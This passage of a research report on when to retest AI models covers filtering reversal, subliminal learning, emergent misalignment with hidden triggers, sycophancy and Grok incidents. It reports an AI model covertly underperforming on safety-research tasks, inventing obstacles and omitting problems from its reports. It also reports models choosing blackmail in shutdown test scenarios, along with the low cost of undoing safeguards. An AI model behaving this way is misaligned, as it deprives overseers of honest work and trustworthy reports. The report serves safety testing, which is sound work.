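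The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific papers from the removed field. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added in post-training within a few hundred steps. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles soon defeated circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text, but the same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge.

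Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat 10,000 training steps as roughly what it takes to recover the performance lost to filtering. They estimate that one such run needs about ten hours on an H200 chip, which costs around $50, and that reversing the safeguard costs less than $100. At that rate, a few hundred steps against a post-training safeguard would cost a dollar or two. Filtering is therefore many times more expensive to reverse, but almost anyone with the weights, the right data and the skill to use them could still afford it. The estimate doesn't include finding the data and acquiring the skill, which may be the larger obstacles.

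Maiwald and colleagues' experiments directly measured the cost of restoring an ability left out of pretraining, though on a different kind of model. They trained networks that predict protein sequences on data without any proteins from viruses, then fine-tuned them on the viral proteins. The networks recovered almost all of the missing ability. For the largest, with 3 billion parameters, this took $47 to $79 of computing. A network with 20 times as many parameters as another needed roughly 30 to 80 times as much computation.

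Other evidence also suggests that filtering affects larger models more. In Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), removing individual tokens from the training text made the largest models perform on the removed subject as if they had trained with less than a 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents made them perform as if they had trained with about a 30th. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their original training data to recover, but they note that Rathi and Radford found otherwise. Nobody can safely extrapolate from these small models to what a leading model would need to recover.

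How permanent a gap in pretraining is depends on who has the model's weights. An operator without the weights cannot fill the gap, but someone who has downloaded them can, possibly for less than the price of a pair of shoes. The analogy with criminal history fails here, because no one can change a person's past offences.

The missing knowledge can also be supplied without changing the model's weights. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions together with a passage that contained the answer, as a search tool might, the models answered well. A test showing that a model lacks some knowledge is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will perform if it can look that knowledge up.

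### Traits hidden in numbers

A model's origins might matter in a less obvious way. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure clearly. Experimenters tell a "teacher" model in a prompt that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, fine-tune a "student" model on the rest without the prompt about cats, and ask the student for its favourite animal. The student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

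In Cloud and colleagues' experiments this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, and generally failed when they did not. They also had a mathematical argument for why a shared starting point matters. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, works through a version of it. Suppose both models start with weights $\theta_0$, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher to $\theta_0 + \Delta$. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, the teacher's outputs change by about $J\Delta$. A student that learns to match those outputs under squared error takes a first step in the direction

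$$d \approx \mathbb{E}\left[J^{\top}J\right]\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot d \approx \mathbb{E}\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The step points at least partly towards the teacher or at right angles to it. This holds for any inputs, which is why lists of numbers could be enough. In a small network for reading handwritten digits, Madl found that the angle between $d$ and $\Delta$, measured before the student's training, predicted very well how much would transfer.

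If the student starts from different weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides $\Delta$, so the argument no longer applies. This does not prove that transfer between models with different starting weights is impossible.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that this is possible. They used small research models whose makers had published several versions with different initial weights or a different order of training data, and they retrained two versions. For each pairing of teacher and student, they counted the students that came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

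| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same base model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these rates are well above chance, so a shared base is not necessary. It still makes a very large difference, at least when the data consists of numbers. Two models with the same design, and even the same initial weights, responded quite differently to identical fine-tuning data if they were pretrained on the same text in a different order.

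The advantage of a shared base mostly disappears in on-policy distillation, where the student writes ordinary text and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next token. This gives the student much more information than a list of numbers does. Tang and colleagues found transfer between different bases, with no consistent advantage for matched ones. In 13 of a wider set of 30 pairs, a teacher from a different base passed on more of the preference than a matched teacher did. Madl also found, in language models, that preferences for single words passed between separately trained bases. Developers increasingly use on-policy distillation in post-training, so a different base is poor protection against inheriting a teacher's faults.

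It is uncertain how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended heavily on the size of the adapter, a small set of added weights that many people train instead of the full model, and that it vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, but in a much smaller model. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training but in only 13% with an empty prompt, so a tester who used the empty prompt would have seen almost no effect.

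A model's lineage is therefore worth recording, even though it proves little by itself. If a teacher model has failed a safety test, testers should run the same test on its students, including those built on a different base model and those whose training data looks clean.

### Architecture

Much less is known about the effect of architecture. Tang and colleagues compared architectures, but the two families also differ in size and training text, so the comparison does not isolate that effect. Tice and colleagues deliberately held architecture constant, and Maiwald and colleagues studied only one design.

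These experiments show that models with the same architecture can behave very differently. Tice and colleagues' base models all share one design, but their rates of misaligned choices ranged from 1% to 74% depending on their training data and when it was introduced. Tang and colleagues found large differences even between earlier and later snapshots of a single model. A snapshot from very early in pretraining could pass a preference to later ones but picked up almost nothing from them.

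Architecture does not yet meet even the standard for a risk marker that Kraemer and colleagues set for people, because these studies do not show that it predicts harm when training is the same. Testing this would require training two architectures on the same text in the same order, with the same post-training and the same tests, and running each several times so that chance differences are not mistaken for an effect of architecture. This gap may matter little for retesting, since a new architecture normally comes with a new base model, which is already reason enough to repeat the tests.

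## Fine-tuning: small training runs that change behaviour broadly

A short fine-tuning run on narrow data can change behaviour well outside the area the data cover, which we would not expect if fine-tuning worked like a stable factor in a person. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. The resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

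### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The rate depends heavily on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that they picked the eight afterwards because those questions brought out interesting behaviour. The 6% is therefore the fairer estimate.

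*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control conditions that make it hard to blame fine-tuning in general. One model was trained on the same requests, but with secure code as the answers. Another was trained on the same insecure answers, but the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The second control is more informative because the assistant's answers are identical and only the apparent reason for them differs.

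Very little of the network has to change. Many of these experiments use LoRA, a way of training a small adapter that, according to Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, typically updates less than 1% of a model's parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work that produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind. Such an adapter changes one weight matrix by

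$$\Delta W = b\,a^{\top},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are vectors. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, this means training 10,240 numbers instead of about 26 million. A tester therefore can't dismiss a fine-tuning run because the adapter was small.

The kind of misbehaviour also depends on the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* summarises earlier work which found that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things directly. A model could pass a test for one kind of misbehaviour and still show the other.

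### Misbehaviour that appears only with a trigger

In another variant, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. The model's broader misalignment also appeared only with the trigger, so a tester who reran the original safety questions without it would have found nothing wrong.

That model had a deliberately planted trigger, but Dubiński and colleagues found that triggers can also form by accident. They tried several ways of preventing or repairing emergent misalignment, then asked the models the usual questions with and without a feature of the training data. The first row of the table covers a single question, and the other rows are averages over eight.

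| Training | Model | Feature added to the test prompt | Misaligned without it | Misaligned with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% recipes for poisonous fish dishes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | The user is bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary helpful chat | GPT-4o | Instruction to format the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
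| Insecure code, then 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful chat | GPT-4o | Instruction to format the answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | The question is framed as material for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The last row weakens the evidence from the original control. Training GPT-4.1 on the code was not harmless even when the code was requested for teaching, although the corresponding rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

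Training on ordinary chat afterwards helped a lot, but the 0.41% rate of misaligned answers in the third row is easy to miss by chance. Even with the right prompt, a tester would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer, since $0.9959^{730} \approx 0.05$. With the wrong prompt, even many more answers might not be enough.

The training examples need not look harmful either. Dubiński and colleagues reused a dataset from another paper by Betley's group. It included 90 questions whose answers fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. These questions shared an unusual formatting instruction and were mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. After training, GPT-4.1 normally behaved well and identified itself as ChatGPT, but when a question carried the formatting instruction, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. A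 reviewer reading the 90 answers one at a time would have had little reason to reject any of them.

### A shift in the character the model plays

The most common explanation is that the training changes which character the model plays. After pretraining, a model can imitate many characters, and the helpful assistant is only one of them. Someone who slips security holes into a program without warning the user is probably careless or malicious, so training on thousands of answers that do this may push the model towards playing such a character, who would also give bad answers about medicine. This would explain why it made such a difference in the original experiment when the user asked for insecure code for a class, since a decent person might agree to write it for that purpose.

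*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises work by Wang and colleagues, who found features inside a model that correspond to a "misaligned persona". The activity of these features predicts emergent misalignment, and the researchers could raise or lower it by manipulating the features.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a structure in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful training. The model processed the same answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity came from the description of the speaker. The differences lay in similar directions for four unrelated subjects, including code.

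Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions, this replaces each activity vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h.$$

Removing the persona directions reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The third step of the causal test requires interventions like these.

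The first intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so it may have prevented misalignment simply by blocking the training. That objection doesn't apply to the second. More awkwardly, the two kinds of code did not differ as expected. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and models trained on the teaching version 4.5% to 8.0%. These results all come from one fairly small model, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still describes the cause as an open question, because researchers have tested competing explanations on different models and data.

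Nadaf also tried three ways of repairing finished models by editing their weights, but none removed the disposition. A repair changes the weights again, so the model needs another round of tests afterwards.

### How often it happens

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters separately on secure and insecure code. The models then completed 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model wrote that it would end the friendship when trained on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun when trained on insecure code.

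The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and three others showed it in one. The two that showed it in both runs had more than 200 billion parameters, which is worrying because leading models are large. Training on bad medical advice caused the effect more reliably than training on insecure code, and made all 12 models score worse. That result is less surprising, since the test included questions about harm and safety that the medical data nearly covered. In their pretraining experiments, Tice and colleagues had also used bad advice to produce broad misalignment in much smaller models.

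When models were fine-tuned on insecure code, misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. This makes emergent misalignment look much more preventable than the first reports suggested, but developers still need to run the tests. Qwen3-235B showed no misalignment up to step 24 of 40 in one run, but only up to step 12 in the other, though the runs differed only in their random seeds. A stopping point that worked once may therefore be too late the next time.

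Early stopping may also hide some of the misalignment. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did only about as badly as the version trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained, misaligned version.

Of the 15 cases in which a model became less truthful or more misaligned, only five involved both, so one test could not replace another.

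### Safety training that survived later training

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found much more stability in agents tested on 144 tasks with simulated tools. In these tasks, the danger usually comes from carrying out a reasonable request carelessly. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. Before safety training, the model guessed a number and changed the record, but after it, the model asked for the dose.

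The training used pairs of recorded attempts at the same task. In safety training, the model learned to prefer the attempt with the higher safety score, and in helpfulness training, the one with the higher helpfulness score. Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on half the tasks and tested them on the other half. One model scored the training data and another scored the tests, so the agents could not succeed by learning the quirks of a single scoring model.

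To measure how much safety training survived, Plaut compared three versions of each model. If $S$ is the average safety score,

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}.$$

Suppose a model scores 1.5 after helpfulness training alone, 2.5 after safety training alone, and 2.3 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Persistence is then (2.3 − 1.5) / (2.5 − 1.5), or 80%. In the experiment, persistence averaged 84% and ranged from 64% to 105% across models. When helpfulness training came first, almost none of the helpfulness gain remained after safety training.

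A less encouraging explanation for these results is that the helpfulness training may not have worked well. Plaut doubts this but has not ruled it out. If that training had done nothing, the model trained on both would be identical to the model trained only on safety. The formula would then give 100% and helpfulness persistence would be zero, both close to what Plaut found. The helpfulness training did have some effect, but a small one.

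Across all the training runs, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness ($R^2 = 0.77$), so part of the safety that persisted may have been a general reluctance to act.

Plaut's finding is compatible with emergent misalignment. In Plaut's recordings, safety and helpfulness scores were almost uncorrelated ($R^2 = 0.01$), so preferring the more helpful attempt gave the model little consistent push towards harm, whereas every insecure-code example pushed it that way. Plaut's models were also well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects from code. Finally, Plaut tested safety on tasks similar to the training tasks, while Betley and colleagues looked for harm far from the training data. An agent could therefore keep asking about missing doses even if its behaviour had changed on other kinds of task.

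An experiment could separate these explanations by fine-tuning three copies of one large, safety-trained agent, one on helpfulness, one on secure code and one on insecure code. All three would then take both the tool tasks and the unrelated questions. If the insecure-code copy handled the tool tasks safely but gave misaligned answers to the unrelated questions, the choice of test would explain much of the disagreement. If it failed both, the training data would be the better explanation.

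### Training on cases like the test

Developers also fine-tune models to fix failures that a test has found. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined how this affects the test. Earlier Claude models had sometimes chosen blackmail in a fictional scenario where an engineer was about to shut them down. The researchers averaged the results of three such tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

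When tested on dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Kutasov and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave, and the rate fell only to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

The near-perfect score was misleading, because training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit. Similarly, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such dilemmas and had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

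A different dataset did better. In its conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, so Claude had no decision to make and no tools to use. About 3 million tokens of these conversations lowered the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model had the best overall result on the audit. Fine-tuning can therefore spread good behaviour broadly as well as bad. But both kinds of training brought the test score to 1%, so repeating the original test could not have revealed the difference between the resulting models.

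Kutasov and colleagues also found that some of their improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever earns a high score. This agrees with Plaut, but it was a weak test because the reinforcement learning used tasks meant to make the model more harmless, which were unlikely to undo the earlier training.

### GPT-6 Astra and safety research

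In November 2026, OpenAI reported a fault in GPT-6 Astra that its ordinary tests had not revealed. Company researchers had noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when they used it for safety research. To check this, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with identical technical content, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* from IT之家. Only the names in the code, the comments and the documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable.

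Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. thezvi's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's explanation that Astra's written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to do worse, and that its monitors did not flag most of these sessions. Yet OpenAI's general alignment tests had found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Both results can be correct, because a model can violate fewer restrictions while covertly doing less of certain work.

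OpenAI's evidence suggests that excessive caution caused the poor work. IT之家 reports that the gap was still 4.7 percentage points after the researchers removed explicit refusals and cases where Astra had written down a decision to withhold help. It shrank to 0.75 points when they removed every attempt in which Astra had expressed even brief ethical doubt. The filtering alone can't prove this, since the remaining attempts may differ in other ways. But an instruction to be careful, which was a direct intervention, made the gap 50% larger, as expected if caution was the cause.

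The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, so post-training introduced it. One fine-tuning dataset made models more likely to invent restrictions, and the gap disappeared when OpenAI subtracted the weight change associated with that dataset from the finished model. But further experiments did not show that the dataset could explain the behaviour by itself. A developer that can't trace a known fault to its source, even with all the training data and intermediate versions, has little chance of predicting an unknown fault by reading the data.

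Later versions got worse in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI scrapped the release because the model, though better at complex tasks, was worse at staying within users' limits and at describing what it had done. An OpenAI summary quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and OpenAI had to adjust its refusals after finding that it was less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

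### Which tests can be skipped

After a model's weights change, a tester should assume that every earlier result about how the model tends to behave is out of date, including results on refusals, honesty, cooperation, staying within permissions and effort on different kinds of work. This applies even when the training data looks harmless. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which benign fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.5%.

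After fine-tuning, the operator can skip tests whose outcome the weights cannot affect. For example, an operator who has confirmed that the software around the model blocks all network access does not need to check this again, because new weights do not remove the block. The operator does need to repeat any test of whether the agent looks for a way around it.

It is less clear whether tests for missing knowledge need repeating after fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia did not restore the dangerous biology knowledge they had filtered out of the pretraining data. It may be reasonable to skip a knowledge test after a short run on unrelated data, provided the model lacked the knowledge before. If the model had the knowledge but refused to share it, the tester has to check again.

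Testers can still use the fine-tuning data to write better prompts. They should put some of their ordinary safety questions in the same format as the data, such as Python code or customer emails. This catches only part of the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant, hoping that the model would tie the bad behaviour to that prompt. The model later gave misaligned answers under a prompt that called it "a maximally truth-seeking AI", which few testers would have thought to try.

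Testers also need some questions that nobody has used for training, and they should put them to the old and new models under the same conditions. OpenAI could tell that Astra's gap was new only because it ran the same pairs of tasks on Sol. An operator that receives a new version through the developer's service usually has neither the training data nor a list of the tests the developer trained against, so it has even less basis for skipping tests.

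## Two overnight changes to public chatbots: GPT-4o in April 2025 and Grok in July 2025

Users and operators often first learn of a new version from a change in behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI retrained GPT-4o, and within days ChatGPT, which ran on it, was flattering people and encouraging their impulsive decisions. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X. OpenAI traced its problem to the model's weights, while xAI blamed the instructions given to the model.

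### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the April update went wrong. Each update involves new post-training, including reinforcement learning. In that step, an answer's score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

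Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up a share $s$ of the total score, training favours the flattering answer when

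$$0.6(1-s) + 0.9s > 0.8(1-s) + 0.4s, \qquad\text{that is, when } s > \tfrac{2}{7} \approx 0.29.$$

Two changes that each added 0.15 to $s$ would be harmless separately but harmful together. Something similar may have happened to GPT-4o. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI called this an early assessment and described no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The possibility is still a good reason to test the combined update, even when each change has passed its own tests.

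The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, so they did not test whether the model was too agreeable to ordinary ones. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. The users who got the new model seemed to like it.

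The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the update had just trained the model to improve. A good result was therefore likely whether or not the answers were better. Kutasov and colleagues found the same weakness when they trained Claude on cases like those in their test.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although its statement of how its models should behave discourages sycophancy and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company weighed the testers' unease against the favourable numbers and decided to launch the model.

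OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

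### Grok and the old instructions

Grok answers publicly when people mention it on X. Musk announced on 4 July 2025 that it had improved significantly. Over that weekend, according to PolitiFact, xAI added lines to Grok's published system prompt instructing it to assume the media's viewpoints were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI later blamed different lines.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that it updated code upstream of the bot at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, and that the update unexpectedly brought back discarded instructions. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without any prompting. xAI switched the bot off on X after the instructions had been live for 16 hours. Gold's *xAI issues lengthy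 apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* reported that people could still talk to Grok in private.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove part of a system to see what changes, and these implicated three instructions. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech. A tester who asked isolated, polite questions might have seen little of this.

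Removing a suspected cause and checking whether the harm stops is the third step of the causal test. But xAI published its conclusion without the measurements, and ablating the prompt cannot rule out that the weights contributed. Some outsiders suspected the weights. Before xAI gave its explanation, the computer scientist Talia Ringer said in Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* that the company had probably started using its next model, Grok 4, without announcing it. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* relays a similar argument. The bot had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk, and Grok 4 was known to consult Musk's posts when asked its opinion.

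xAI said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. Yet on 12 July, in a post quoted by Maginative, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt without solving the problem, because too much "garbage" was coming in from the foundation model. The two statements are compatible if the old instructions set off the episode and the weights determined how bad it got. An instruction to match a thread's tone does less damage to a model that won't join in with hate speech under any prompt. xAI could have checked by running the same threads through an older and a newer model, each with and without the three lines.

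In February 2025, users found a new instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI removed it after they pointed it out (Fortune, 2025). In May, according to Platformer, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI responded by publishing its prompts and promising to keep them up to date.

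Publishing Grok's system prompts did not help in July. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched the history of the published prompts, which xAI updated by hand, and did not find the line about political correctness. Outsiders could see only the weekend's edit. Lucas Hansen, who co-founded a nonprofit that informs people about AI, told Fortune (2025) that this edit explained Grok's apparent shift to the right. That may well explain Grok's politics, but anyone who searched the published prompts for the cause of the antisemitic posts would have found the wrong lines.

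### Weights that changed almost as fast as a prompt

| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer changed | Weights, through post-training | Instructions, through code around the model (by xAI's account) |
| Onset | Rollout over two days | Overnight |
| Time live | About four days | 16 hours |
| First response | Edits to the system prompt | Switching the bot off on X |
| Reversal | About 24 hours to restore the earlier version | Deleting the instructions and retesting |
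| What outsiders could see | The behaviour, with no advance announcement | The behaviour, but not the instructions |

The difference in speed is smaller than the analogy with stable and acute factors suggests. New weights may take weeks to produce, but OpenAI put finished ones into ChatGPT in two days and took them out in one. For users, then, post-training can behave like an acute factor. OpenAI could reverse the change this quickly only because it could still serve the earlier version. Training the sycophancy out of the new model would presumably have taken longer.

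OpenAI's first repair was to edit the system prompt and keep the new weights, which complicates testing further. By Monday morning, ChatGPT had run three versions of GPT-4o within five days: the old weights, the new weights with the original prompt, and the new weights with the edited prompt. A test run on Wednesday was of a different model from the one in use that weekend.

The name "Grok" could refer to systems that behaved differently even at the same moment. xAI said the fault affected no other service built on its models, so a tester who reached Grok through one of those services on 8 July could have found nothing wrong while the bot on X was praising Hitler.

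### What pinning a version holds constant

Operators whose software calls a model through an API can usually choose between two kinds of name for it. A dated version, or snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, identifies one release. An alias is a name that the developer can redirect to a newer release. OpenAI once offered the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, which it kept pointed at a current version of GPT-4o. Choosing the dated version is called pinning, and it lets the operator decide when to move to a new model.

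The model behind an alias can change often. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists four snapshots behind the alias chat-latest between 5 May and 6 August 2026. The first three were Instant models, and the fourth was the model that ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers were using. Google Cloud also has aliases that switch automatically to the latest stable Gemini model.

An operator can't always tell from a model's name whether it is an alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, but claude-sonnet-4-6 as a fixed snapshot. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names with the 4.6 generation. The operator has to read the documentation or, where the service reports it, log the exact version that produced each answer.

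Even when an operator pins a model's name correctly, parts of the system can still change. Anthropic keeps the weights constant but may change the software that serves them, including the safety classifiers, the request router and the logic that picks each next token. It says these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. In February 2026, OpenAI changed its serving software to make GPT-5.2 about 40% faster with the same weights. In March, it fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images but kept the model's name.

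Faults in serving software can also be significant. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers on and off in August and early September 2025. In the worst hour, one bug misrouted 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. A short test could have missed every affected request.

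Pinning is also temporary, because developers retire old versions. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave users of some image models six months' notice in June 2026. In May 2026, xAI gave two weeks' notice that it would shut down Grok 4.1 Fast and several other models, as Willison noted. An operator whose safety tests take more than two weeks to run and review would have to switch to an untested model or take its agent offline.

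### Claude Code in spring 2026

The best-documented recent case of behaviour changing while the weights stayed the same involves Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Users complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes in the software around the model:

| Change | Live in 2026 | Effect |
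|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found it less intelligent |
| A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| A system prompt line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

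None of this affected operators who called the same models directly through the API, but it did affect the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents. Two operators could therefore have recorded the same version of Claude while running noticeably different agents.

Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort before the first change, and it told users about the new default. Its checks did not catch the problems with the other two changes. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed it. Many staff were also using different builds from the public (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic had tested the new prompt line for several weeks without finding a problem. It found the 3% drop only later, when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used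 a broader set of evaluations.

A drop of that size is hard to detect. If an agent's success rate fell from 70% to 67%, a tester would need roughly 3,800 independent attempts with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing both prompts on the same tasks can reduce that number, but a few dozen tasks would still be far too few.

Outsiders also had some success using session logs. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her analysis, but the symptoms match closely, according to InfoQ. An operator that keeps its logs can make the same comparison without knowing what the developer has changed.

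Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. This is demanding for a part of the agent that takes minutes to edit, but a two-sentence instruction had just got through weeks of narrower testing.

### Testing for changes that nobody announces

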